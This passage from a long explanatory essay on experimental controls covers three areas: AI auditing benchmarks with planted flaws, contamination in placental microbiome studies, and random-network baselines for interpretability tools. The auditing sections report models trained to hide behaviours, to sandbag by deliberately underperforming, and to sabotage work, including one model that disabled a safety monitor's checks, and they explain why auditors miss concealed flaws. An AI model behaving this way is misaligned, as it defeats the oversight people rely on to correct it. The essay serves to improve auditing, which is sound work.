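The other six may still have learned their behaviours to some degree. A behaviour designed to be subtle may appear in fewer than half of all answers, and a model can fail the comparison if unmodified Qwen flatters people nearly as much. Sheshadri and colleagues had applied a weaker standard to their Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Because the standards and base models differ, the screening doesn't show that half of the main AuditBench results are unsound.

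Researchers have to check that the target models display their planted flaws before using them to test an auditing tool. If only 7 of 13 targets have their documented flaw, a perfect tool would find seven, and the researchers would record a hit rate of 54% and blame the tool for missing the other six. The opposite error is also possible. A tool that picks up leftover traces of the training data could name the intended behaviour of a model that never displays it, and the researchers would credit the tool with finding a flaw that isn't there.

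Screening selects the models with the most obvious behaviour, which can make an audit look better than it would on subtler cases. Home COVID-19 tests had the same problem, as they looked much better when tried on people who already felt ill.

Kane and colleagues' own method tests how quickly a model learns a behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on examples that openly show the behaviour, but updates only a small random share of the trainable parameters, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden setting should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. Neither model learns it if too few parameters can change, and both do if all of them can.

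The method separated all seven screened models from unmodified Qwen3-14B. But that control had not gone through AuditBench's extra training, so some of the difference could come from the training rather than the hidden behaviour. An earlier experiment in the same paper used better controls. Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their answers, and trained a control for each on the same user prompts with good answers throughout. The method separated all five pairs, while ten ways of prompting the models to reveal themselves did not. The auditor still has to guess which behaviour to test for, and the paper gives no false positive or false negative rate.

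A target may also contain an unintended flaw. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched their agent's transcripts for anything unexpected, they found that some targets continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This fault appeared in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO to conceal their planted behaviour. A bug had put user messages in place of the model's answers in about 11% of the KTO training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The mislabelled RNA controls in sequencing were a similar problem, and both problems were found only when someone tested the controls.

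### Planted flaws judged as spike-ins

Egan and colleagues' five criteria for a chromatin spike-in fit planted behaviours unevenly.

*Every sample contains the same amount.* A model is a file, so researchers can give every tool an exact copy of the same target, whereas pipetted amounts always vary slightly. The strength of the flaw still varies from one behaviour to another. Denain and Steinhardt varied the strength of one of theirs by printing the telltale number on 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the training images.

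A planted behaviour is in place before the audit begins, so it tests every step of the audit. But researchers usually add it to a finished model. A flaw that arose early in training would have gone through the later stages, which might have weakened it, spread it or taught the model to conceal it.

A spike-in shouldn't interfere with the sample, and planted behaviours have a mixed record on this. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The models scored 86% as high as the original on a conversation test, and some gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor questioning such a model has to deal with damage that a commercial model wouldn't have. AuditBench seems to have done better, since the three models its makers checked kept about 95% of the original's instruction-following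 score.

*Its signal is unmistakable.* A spike-in can stand out harmlessly because sequencing doesn't involve searching for it. A planted behaviour must be unmistakable to whoever scores the audit but must not look planted to the auditor, who is searching for it. Scoring is already difficult because Llama has quirks of its own, and an agent that correctly reports one of those gets no credit.

A spike-in control should work with any sample and any antibody, and its auditing equivalent should work with any model and any auditing tool. AuditBench's planted behaviours don't meet this standard. Text completion with the scaffold found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, far more than on the others. The tool asks the target to continue a document, which is what those models were trained to do.

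### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

A planted flaw is commutable if two tools compare in the same way on planted flaws as on natural ones. AuditBench's targets can't all be commutable, because the ranking of tools reverses between some of them and a natural flaw can match at most one ranking. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, the tools that work on activations averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for ordinary chat. On conversation-trained models with KTO, they averaged 3.8 points less than chat.

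*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that planted flaws can be artificially easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues collected 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first few tokens. When they translated the average difference into words, the words pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added the difference to the model's activations as a steering vector, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

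An AI agent received these results and could also put five questions to the fine-tuned model and the original model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent with 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39%. For the finer details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

The researchers found little or no trace of this kind after the kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. A tool that reads these traces could therefore do very well on planted flaws and poorly on flaws that arise in ordinary training. The tool also needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

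Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model learns to represent that theme all the time. When they mixed in a tenth as much unrelated text as training data, the traces weakened considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably name even the general subject, but some models also learned the planted facts less well. AuditBench is consistent with this explanation, since its conversation-trained models had an equal share of ordinary conversations in their training data and were harder to audit, but the two sets of models differ in other ways too.

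Slocum, Minder and colleagues report another giveaway in *Believe It or Not* (2025). Auditors could expose facts planted through synthetic documents by asking a model about its surprising beliefs. The paper advises making sure the documents never describe the facts as surprising.

Wang and colleagues disagree about the remedy. They found that mixing in chat data could make a model's conversation and reasoning less like the original's, and they advise against doing it by default. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers and then blend the result with the original model:

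merged parameters = (1 − q) × original parameters + q × trained parameters

A lower q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour.

They also found that planted flaws aren't always too easy to find. Among 19 small models with planted quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Rough training may leave a trace that helps one tool but also damage the model in a way that hinders another. Deliberate concealment can also make a flaw harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models, which they trained directly to underperform, may be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident, because their answers contain no reasoning about it.

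So planted flaws are probably easier than natural ones for tools that compare a model with its earlier self, but for other tools it is unclear whether they are easier or harder. A commutability test would show which, but it needs natural hidden flaws with known answers for comparison, and auditors have very few. Kane and colleagues tested two. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model, tends to express apparent distress after several exchanges, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes reports having run code that it didn't run. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, Qwen reached 64% of the score for fabricated code runs that it reached when all of them could. It reached 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in Qwen. These results are encouraging for the method, but two natural flaws are far too few for a commutability test.

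### Clean models and false alarms

AuditBench contains no clean models, and neither did the 2025 game. An auditor who declared every model guilty would have looked good in both.

Taylor and colleagues deliberately included clean models. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones for another team to judge. The first team checked that each sandbagger scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password, which proved that it had the ability it was hiding. It also checked that each benign model scored no more than five points below the model it came from. The team gave two of the benign models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages halfway through a problem. The third was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked like a large model performing badly.

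After 160 person-hours, the auditors put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. They caught one sandbagger but gave the other a probability of 25% and named it as the only model fit to deploy. In a second round, they could also fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one benign model, but they became less sure that the one they had caught earlier was sandbagging, and they still wrongly flagged two benign models. Training on a single correct answer had restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too.

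Auditing went much better in a game at Anthropic. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and two benign models. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur, and above zero but below 50% for each benign model. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so their average scores overlapped with those of the other two saboteurs. The researcher had to read individual transcripts to tell them apart.

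A false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from three false alarms out of three and none out of two. The first result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 30%, and the second with one as high as about 84%. The first team was also trying to cause false alarms. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a clean model and a compromised twin and asked which was which. This tests whether auditors can tell the two apart, but because they know that exactly one is compromised, it can't show how often they would accuse a model when there was nothing to find.

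The rate matters because most audited models may not have the flaw in question. If p is the share of models with the flaw, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then

chance that a flagged model has the flaw = ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
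|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged models, or 17%, have the flaw. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the audit would flag 19 clean models instead of 190, and 68% of flagged models would have the flaw. Even at the higher false alarm rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1.3%. In AuditBench, every target has a planted behaviour, so p is 1 and the formula gives 100% whatever the false alarm rate is.

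How much it helps an auditor to follow up a flag depends on the flaw. In the Anthropic game, one transcript showed a model that was asked to repair a safety monitor and instead disabled its checks. Anyone who reads that transcript can judge what the model did. Sandbagging is harder to judge because the model leaves only wrong answers, and Taylor and colleagues trained theirs to make the mistakes of a weaker model.

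## Blank and mock samples in the search for placental bacteria

Before DNA sequencing, doctors generally regarded the placenta of a healthy pregnancy as sterile. In *The Placenta Harbors a Unique Microbiome*, Aagaard, Ma and colleagues (2014) reported that it has a sparse bacterial community of its own. In placentas from 320 women, they found a mix of bacteria more like that of the mouth than that of the vagina or gut. The mix also differed between preterm and full-term births. If they were right, babies might first be exposed to bacteria before birth, and bacteria travelling through the blood from diseased gums might contribute to some premature births.

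Laboratories usually test for bacteria by looking for their DNA. In 16S sequencing, they extract the DNA with a commercial kit and use PCR to copy one gene, 16S, which all bacteria have but whose sequence varies between species. Shotgun sequencing instead reads all the DNA in the sample, and in a placenta more than 99% of that DNA is human.

Aagaard and colleagues knew that contamination was a risk with so little bacterial DNA. They used sterile instruments, cut away the outer surfaces of the placenta and extracted DNA from each sample three times. They also ran a blank for every 11 samples, and the blanks produced no 16S sequences.

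### Why contamination dominates small samples

The bacterial DNA in extraction kits comes largely from species that live in soil and water. Salter, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Reagent and laboratory contamination can critically impact sequence-based microbiome analyses*, tested how much this DNA affects results. They grew a pure culture of *Salmonella bongori*, a species they had never seen as a contaminant, and diluted it tenfold five times, from about 100 million cells to about 1,000. Three laboratories then extracted the DNA with different batches of the same kit and copied the 16S gene. One of them did all the sequencing. Any species other than *S. bongori* in the results had to be contamination.

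Sequencing detected only *S. bongori* in the undiluted culture. Its share of the reads fell with dilution, and at 1,000 cells contaminants dominated the results from all three laboratories. The total amount of bacterial DNA stopped falling after three or four dilutions because most of the remaining DNA was background.

If the kit adds the DNA of C bacteria to a sample that contains S bacteria, then

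contamination share = C ÷ (S + C)

With C at 1,000, a round number chosen for illustration, the share changes like this:

| Bacteria in the sample | Share of reads from contamination |
|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The kit adds the same amount of contaminating DNA each time. But PCR and sequencing can produce thousands of reads from almost nothing, so an empty sample may yield as long a list of species as one full of bacteria. The kits that Salter and colleagues tested were often more contaminated than the one in this example. When they tested kits from four manufacturers with shotgun sequencing, contamination dominated at about 10,000 cells with every kit.

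Contamination can also create patterns that look biological. Salter and colleagues describe a study of 20 infants in a refugee camp in Thailand, with swabs taken from the back of the nose every month until the age of two. The bacteria seemed to change as the children grew. However, the laboratory had processed the swabs in chronological order with four batches of kit, and had used the two most contaminated batches for the early swabs. The age pattern disappeared once the researchers removed the contaminants from the data, and they did not find the contaminating species when they processed new portions of the swabs with another batch.

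Several bacteria in the 2014 placenta study also appear on a list that Salter and colleagues compiled from four years of blanks. Two of these are *Burkholderia*, which Aagaard and colleagues found more of in preterm placentas, and *Paenibacillus*, which they found more of in term placentas. The overlap is a reason to suspect contamination but does not prove it. Contamination would produce these differences only if it varied between the two groups, for instance because the laboratory processed them in different batches.

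### The Cambridge study

In 2019 a University of Cambridge team published a study in *Nature* of placentas from 537 women. One part of the study used 80 placentas, all delivered by Caesarean section before labour began. Half came from pregnancies with pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure) or an unusually small baby. The researchers added about 1,100 *S. bongori* cells to a 25-milligram piece of each placenta, then extracted the DNA and sequenced it by both the 16S and shotgun methods.

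The other part used 498 placentas, some of them from the same women, and included vaginal and premature births. The team added no *Salmonella* to these. They extracted DNA from each placenta twice, with kits from two manufacturers, and used 16S sequencing on both extracts. They also ran blanks for each kit box and set their detection thresholds without knowing how the pregnancies had turned out.

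Both methods detected the *Salmonella* in every sample they successfully sequenced. It made up 54% of the 16S reads on average, which also gives a rough upper limit for everything else. If 1,100 cells account for 54% of the reads, the remaining 46% correspond to

1,100 × 46 ÷ 54 ≈ 937 cells

including all the contamination.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 study, in which Aagaard and colleagues estimated that a gram of placenta yielded 0.002 milligrams of bacterial DNA. A typical bacterium contains about 5 femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of DNA, so a 25-milligram piece would hold roughly ten million bacteria. The added *Salmonella* would then have made up about 0.01% of the bacterial reads. The two teams took tissue from somewhat different parts of the placenta, but this difference is unlikely to explain a ten-thousandfold gap.

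The Cambridge team still found DNA from dozens of other species and had to work out where each came from.

| Candidate | Evidence that it came from the placenta | Evidence about its source | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | Shotgun reads in all 79 placentas sequenced both ways | 16S found it in only one; all reads matched a single strain, and the amount depended on the sequencing run | Contamination |
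| *Vibrio cholerae* | Shotgun reads in 14 placentas | 16S found none; the closest match was to Bangladeshi samples sequenced at the same facility | Contamination from another project |
| *Thiohalocapsa halophila* | 16S reads in 71 of 79 placentas | Shotgun found none; strong signal in all five blanks from this part of the study | Contaminated PCR reagents |
| *Deinococcus geothermalis* | Both sequencing methods and both kits agreed; absent from the blanks | Its presence depended on when the team collected the placenta | Probably contaminated rinsing solution |
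| Vaginal *Lactobacillus* species | Both kits agreed | More common after vaginal birth | Real bacteria, acquired during delivery |
| *Streptococcus agalactiae* | Both sequencing methods and both kits agreed; absent from all 47 blanks | No link to kit, date or type of delivery | Present before labour in about 5% of placentas |

*S. agalactiae* can cause fatal infections in newborns, so the team checked it with a third test, a PCR for a different gene. Of 276 placentas, 7 were positive on both this test and 16S sequencing, 14 on 16S sequencing alone and 255 on neither. The two tests agreed on 95% of placentas, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance, because each found nothing in most of them. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

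kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.48, which indicates moderate agreement, far more than chance would produce. The team found no significant link between this species and the pregnancy complications they studied, and concluded that the placenta has no resident bacterial community.

Blanks alone could not have supported that conclusion. Comparison with the blanks did not rule out *D. geothermalis* because they contained only kit reagents and were never exposed to the solution used to rinse the placentas. *E. coli* was missing from four of the five blanks in the first part of the study, probably because it entered the samples during preparation for shotgun sequencing, while the blanks went through 16S sequencing. If the placentas had produced no reads, blanks could not have shown whether the method could detect a few hundred bacteria.

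The added *Salmonella* dealt with that last problem, but it could not show where any other species came from. Without blanks, repeated extractions and records of batches and dates, the other 46% of the 16S reads could have been mistaken for a placental community.

A blank can also come out empty even though it contains contaminating DNA, if too few rounds of PCR copying leave too little to sequence. When Salter and colleagues used only 20 rounds, their most diluted samples produced too little DNA to sequence properly, although contaminants dominated what there was. It is unknown whether the blanks in the 2014 study came out empty for this reason.

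### What remains in dispute

Other teams also failed to find a placental community. *Elimination of “kitome” and “splashome” contamination results in lack of detection* summarises a study by Theis and colleagues of 29 women who had Caesareans before labour. The researchers could not consistently tell the placentas from the background controls, and 28 of the 29 placentas grew no bacteria in culture. In *Deep microbial analysis of multiple placentas*, Kuperman, Zimmerman and colleagues examined 28 placentas with several techniques. Only antibody staining revealed any bacteria, too few for the researchers to consider the tissue colonised.

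Microscopy avoids the problem of DNA in kits, and researchers on both sides have used it. *Visualization of microbes by 16S in situ hybridization* describes a search for bacteria in placentas from 53 women, using a probe that attaches to bacterial RNA inside the tissue. But a few visible bacteria could still have arrived during delivery or handling, and a microscope can't show whether they belong to a lasting community.

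The Cambridge team's choice of tissue leaves some room for disagreement. They sampled the villi, where the baby's blood exchanges substances with the mother's, but some earlier reports of bacteria concerned the basal plate, on the mother's side. Their decision to set aside vaginal species is also debatable, since bacteria can climb into the womb before birth as well as during it. There is strong evidence against a bacterial community in the villi of most healthy placentas, but weaker evidence against occasional or patchy bacteria elsewhere. *Blood microbiome signatures in systemic diseases* still describes claims about bacteria in the womb as contentious.

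### Mock communities and detection bias

"Mock" has several meanings in a laboratory. A mock extraction is a blank. In a mock treatment, the researcher does everything except the active step, for example giving cells the liquid that normally carries a virus, but without the virus. A mock community is a mixture of known species in known amounts.

*Characterization and Demonstration of Mock Communities as Control Reagents* describes mixtures of up to 20 species common in the human gut, in nearly equal amounts. Some consist of whole cells and others of extracted DNA.

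A mock community can expose false positives as well as missed species. *The Salivary Microbiome in Polycystic Ovary Syndrome (PCOS)* reports that sequencing appeared to detect 29 genera (groups of related species) in a mixture of DNA from only 17. Discarding everything below 0.1% of the reads reduced the number to 19. The proportions were also wrong. *Bacteroides* should have accounted for 5% of the reads but accounted for 12%, while *Acinetobacter*, also expected at 5%, accounted for 2%.

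McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019), in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, proposed a simple model of such errors. Each species has a detection efficiency, which depends on how easily its cells break open, how well PCR copies its DNA and so on. For any two species,

observed ratio = true ratio × (efficiency of the first ÷ efficiency of the second)

Their example has three species with relative efficiencies of 1, 18 and 6. The table shows what happens in two samples.

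| Species | Efficiency | Sample 1, true | Sample 1, observed | Sample 2, true | Sample 2, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 4% | 75% | 26% |
| B | 18 | 33% | 72% | 5% | 32% |
| C | 6 | 33% | 24% | 20% | 42% |

Species C's true share falls from 33% in sample 1 to 20% in sample 2, but its measured share rises from 24% to 42%. Sample 1 contains plenty of B, which is easier to detect than C and so reduces C's share of the reads. Sample 2 is mostly A, which is harder to detect than C, so C's share of the reads increases. Comparing percentages between samples can therefore give the wrong answer even when the laboratory treats both samples identically.

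Ratios are safer. The true ratio of C to A falls from 1 to 0.27, and the observed ratio falls by the same factor, from 6 to 1.6, because the efficiencies cancel out.

A researcher who has measured the efficiencies with a mock community can also correct the percentages by dividing each one by its efficiency. For sample 2, dividing 26 by 1, 32 by 18 and 42 by 6 gives 26, 1.8 and 7. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become the true shares of 75%, 5% and 20%.

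McLaren and colleagues tested the model on an existing set of 71 samples, each containing equal amounts of two to seven vaginal species. They estimated the efficiencies from two samples and used them to correct the other 69, which reduced the mean squared error by 93%. Breaking open the cells and extracting their DNA caused the largest distortion, up to 37-fold between two species, compared with about fivefold for PCR. A mock community made of already extracted DNA would not have revealed the distortion from extraction.

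Such a correction carries over to real samples only if the laboratory uses the same procedure for mock and real samples and the mock community contains the species of interest. The mock community's cells must also break open as they do in the real sample. Synthetic RNA controls have to meet the same requirement, called commutability. Bacteria grown in a laboratory may have different cell walls from those in a patient, and substances in the sample can interfere with PCR.

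In a second dataset, researchers had added a mixture of ten bacterial species to stool from eight people and extracted the DNA in three ways. For each extraction method, the errors in the ratios among the ten species were similar from person to person. But the methods differed in how much they favoured the added bacteria over the stool's own, possibly because the two were in different physical condition.

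The model also fails for broad groups of bacteria. A common measure of gut health is the ratio of two such groups, *Bacteroidetes* and *Firmicutes*. According to McLaren and colleagues, the measured ratio could be nearly accurate or off by a factor of 100, depending on which *Firmicutes* species dominates.

The correction also cannot remove contamination. The model multiplies the amount of each species in the sample by that species' efficiency, so an absent species should produce no reads, however high its efficiency. Contamination adds reads even when the species is absent from the sample. For a placenta with no bacteria, the correction would only make the measurement of the kit's bacteria more accurate.

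### Bacteria reported in tumours

Software can also produce false bacterial signals after the laboratory work is done. Poore and colleagues searched the DNA sequences in a large public collection of tumour samples for reads that were not human. In 2020 they reported that 33 types of cancer each had a distinctive mixture of microbes, and that microbial traces in the blood might be used for diagnosis.

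Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two serious errors. First, most of the sequences labelled as bacterial were human. The reference database included unfinished bacterial genomes contaminated with human sequences, so the software matched human reads to bacteria. Second, a step meant to adjust the data gave each cancer type an artificial signature, even for microbes with no reads. Those microbes could have served as negative controls, since an undetected species can't help to identify a cancer.

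A later reanalysis of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, found that many of the original counts, which at least a dozen other studies had used, were more than 1,000 times too high. The original team defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing in part that an independent group had confirmed the differences between cancers. Some tumours may well contain bacteria, but that would not make the published counts correct. The original paper was retracted in 2024, and *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* reports that a paper building on the same work was retracted in 2025.

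### The 2025 guidelines

In *Guidelines for preventing and reporting contamination in low-biomass microbiome studies*, Fierer, Leung and colleagues (2025) set out an international group's advice for handling samples with few bacteria at every stage from collection to data analysis. The advice includes minimum standards for reporting contamination and the steps taken to remove it.

Much of the practical advice in this field goes back to Salter and colleagues. They recommended running blanks for every batch of collection fluid, extraction kit and PCR reagents, and processing samples in random order so that contamination in one batch is not mistaken for a difference between patients. They also advised recording which batch each sample went through and repeating any surprising result with another batch. *Probiotics as Microbiome Modulators in Male Infertility* also recommends diluted mock communities,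 which show how few bacteria the method can detect, and measuring the total bacterial DNA in each sample.

Published lists of known contaminants are a poor substitute for a study's own blanks. The lists differ widely between studies, according to *Decoding the microbial blueprint of pancreatic cancer*, and Salter and colleagues found that contaminants differed even between batches of one kit. A list could also lead researchers to discard a species that really lives in the tissue.

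Many studies still lack these controls. *Reproductive tract and follicular fluid microbiota and probiotic interventions in IVF/ICSI outcomes* checked fertility studies for four precautions: PCR blanks, extraction blanks, sterile sampling and software to remove contaminants. Only five studies used all four, and those five still supported a link between *Lactobacillus* in the womb lining and successful treatment, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole association.

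## Random and untrained networks as blanks for interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers can use an untrained neural network as a blank. Its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are still random, so it has learned nothing. If a tool produces equally convincing explanations for this network and a trained one, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the tool has found something the trained network learned.

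### The dead salmon

The best-known blank of this kind comes from brain scanning. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the scan where the signal seemed to track the photographs. The analysis divided the scan into thousands of small cubes and tested each one, but it didn't correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, a scan with 10,000 cubes will contain about ten false positives, whatever is in the scanner.

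*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability tools produce similar false findings. Its demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations told positive from negative better than chance.

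Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these, but not effects that are far above chance and equally large in a random network. Researchers therefore also have to compare the trained network directly with the random one. The paper includes a formal test of this kind for classifiers, which eliminated some false findings and made other effects much smaller.

An explanation can pass the comparison with a random network and still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well. For example, a network may have two pathways that can each produce the right answer. A researcher who disables one sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Comparison with a random network can't reveal this mistake, so finding it requires further experiments on the trained network, such as disabling both pathways at once.

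### Random weights and random labels

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the random-network test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

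Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used blanks that don't depend on a network. They trained networks to tell T-shapes from L-shapes on noisy backgrounds, so they knew which pixels mattered. They then compared sixteen explanation methods with random maps and with edge detectors, which use only the image. Popular methods often did no better than these blanks.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the model represents the property, or only that the probe is good at memorising. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to distinguish these explanations. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the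 probe has to memorise each word's label.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence about the network, because its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 26 points instead of 5.

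### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well a language model can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

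For each of 100 features per SAE, a large Llama model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples had really activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model tested, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the scoring method. Many features in a random network respond to a single token, and a description like "activates on the word *file*" is easy to write and check, so these features score well without being interesting.

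In a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small trained transformer and ran a sparse autoencoder on it. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the others.

Heap and colleagues' data support this defence, because a fairly simple measurement revealed a difference that the standard score had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of trained networks, as expected if later features are more abstract, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer.

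The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its title at the 2026 ICLR conference attributes the problem to the metrics. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published negative results on SAEs in 2025, also saw far more structure in the features than chance would produce. They warned that an average score can mislead because it doesn't penalise an SAE for features that are hard to interpret but active very often.

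### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE approximates each activation as a sum,

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each z is its strength, usually zero. One part of the SAE, the encoder, works out the strengths. The other, the decoder, stores the directions.

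The researchers built three baselines. The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so training can adjust only the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can turn each one by up to about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point). The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each feature, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder directions.

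They trained all of these on 500 million tokens of web text, mainly using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and they compared the SAEs on four tests:

- Reconstruction measures how much of the variation in the activations the sum reproduces.
- Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it.
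- Probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new examples. Guessing scores 0.5.
- Editing replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages the success of the change and the preservation of everything else.

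In the paper's summary, the best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. On probing, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, and on editing they scored 0.73 and 0.72. The results for one common type of SAE show that these baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline.

| | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
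| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result resembles the dead salmon fMRI result. Among tens of thousands of random features, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

The editing result is less damaging than it looks. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would make none of the intended change but preserve everything else. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, so it could barely edit at all. In the other two places tested, a later layer of Gemma and the middle of Llama-3-8B, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could barely show a difference there.

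The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing, but it isn't very random. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. If a feature turns 37 degrees towards a useful direction, their cosine similarity can rise from about 0 to 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed turns of only 18 degrees, enough to raise the similarity to about 0.3, the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. A good score seems to require some learning, but only a small amount.

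"Match" is also too strong a word for the overall results. Across layers and models, trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three training runs per SAE, some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

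When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. One of the other designs found only 3 but reproduced about 67% of the variation. Since TopK's success shows that the task was possible, the other designs' failure shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

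An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version criticises only the evaluation methods, and the comparison with random baselines supports only that narrower criticism. If a good SAE and a poor one get similar scores, a researcher can't tell from the scores which kind they have.

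### Metrics that pass the test

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used blanks to test the metrics themselves. Using image models, they compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. A useful metric should score the trained SAEs well above both.

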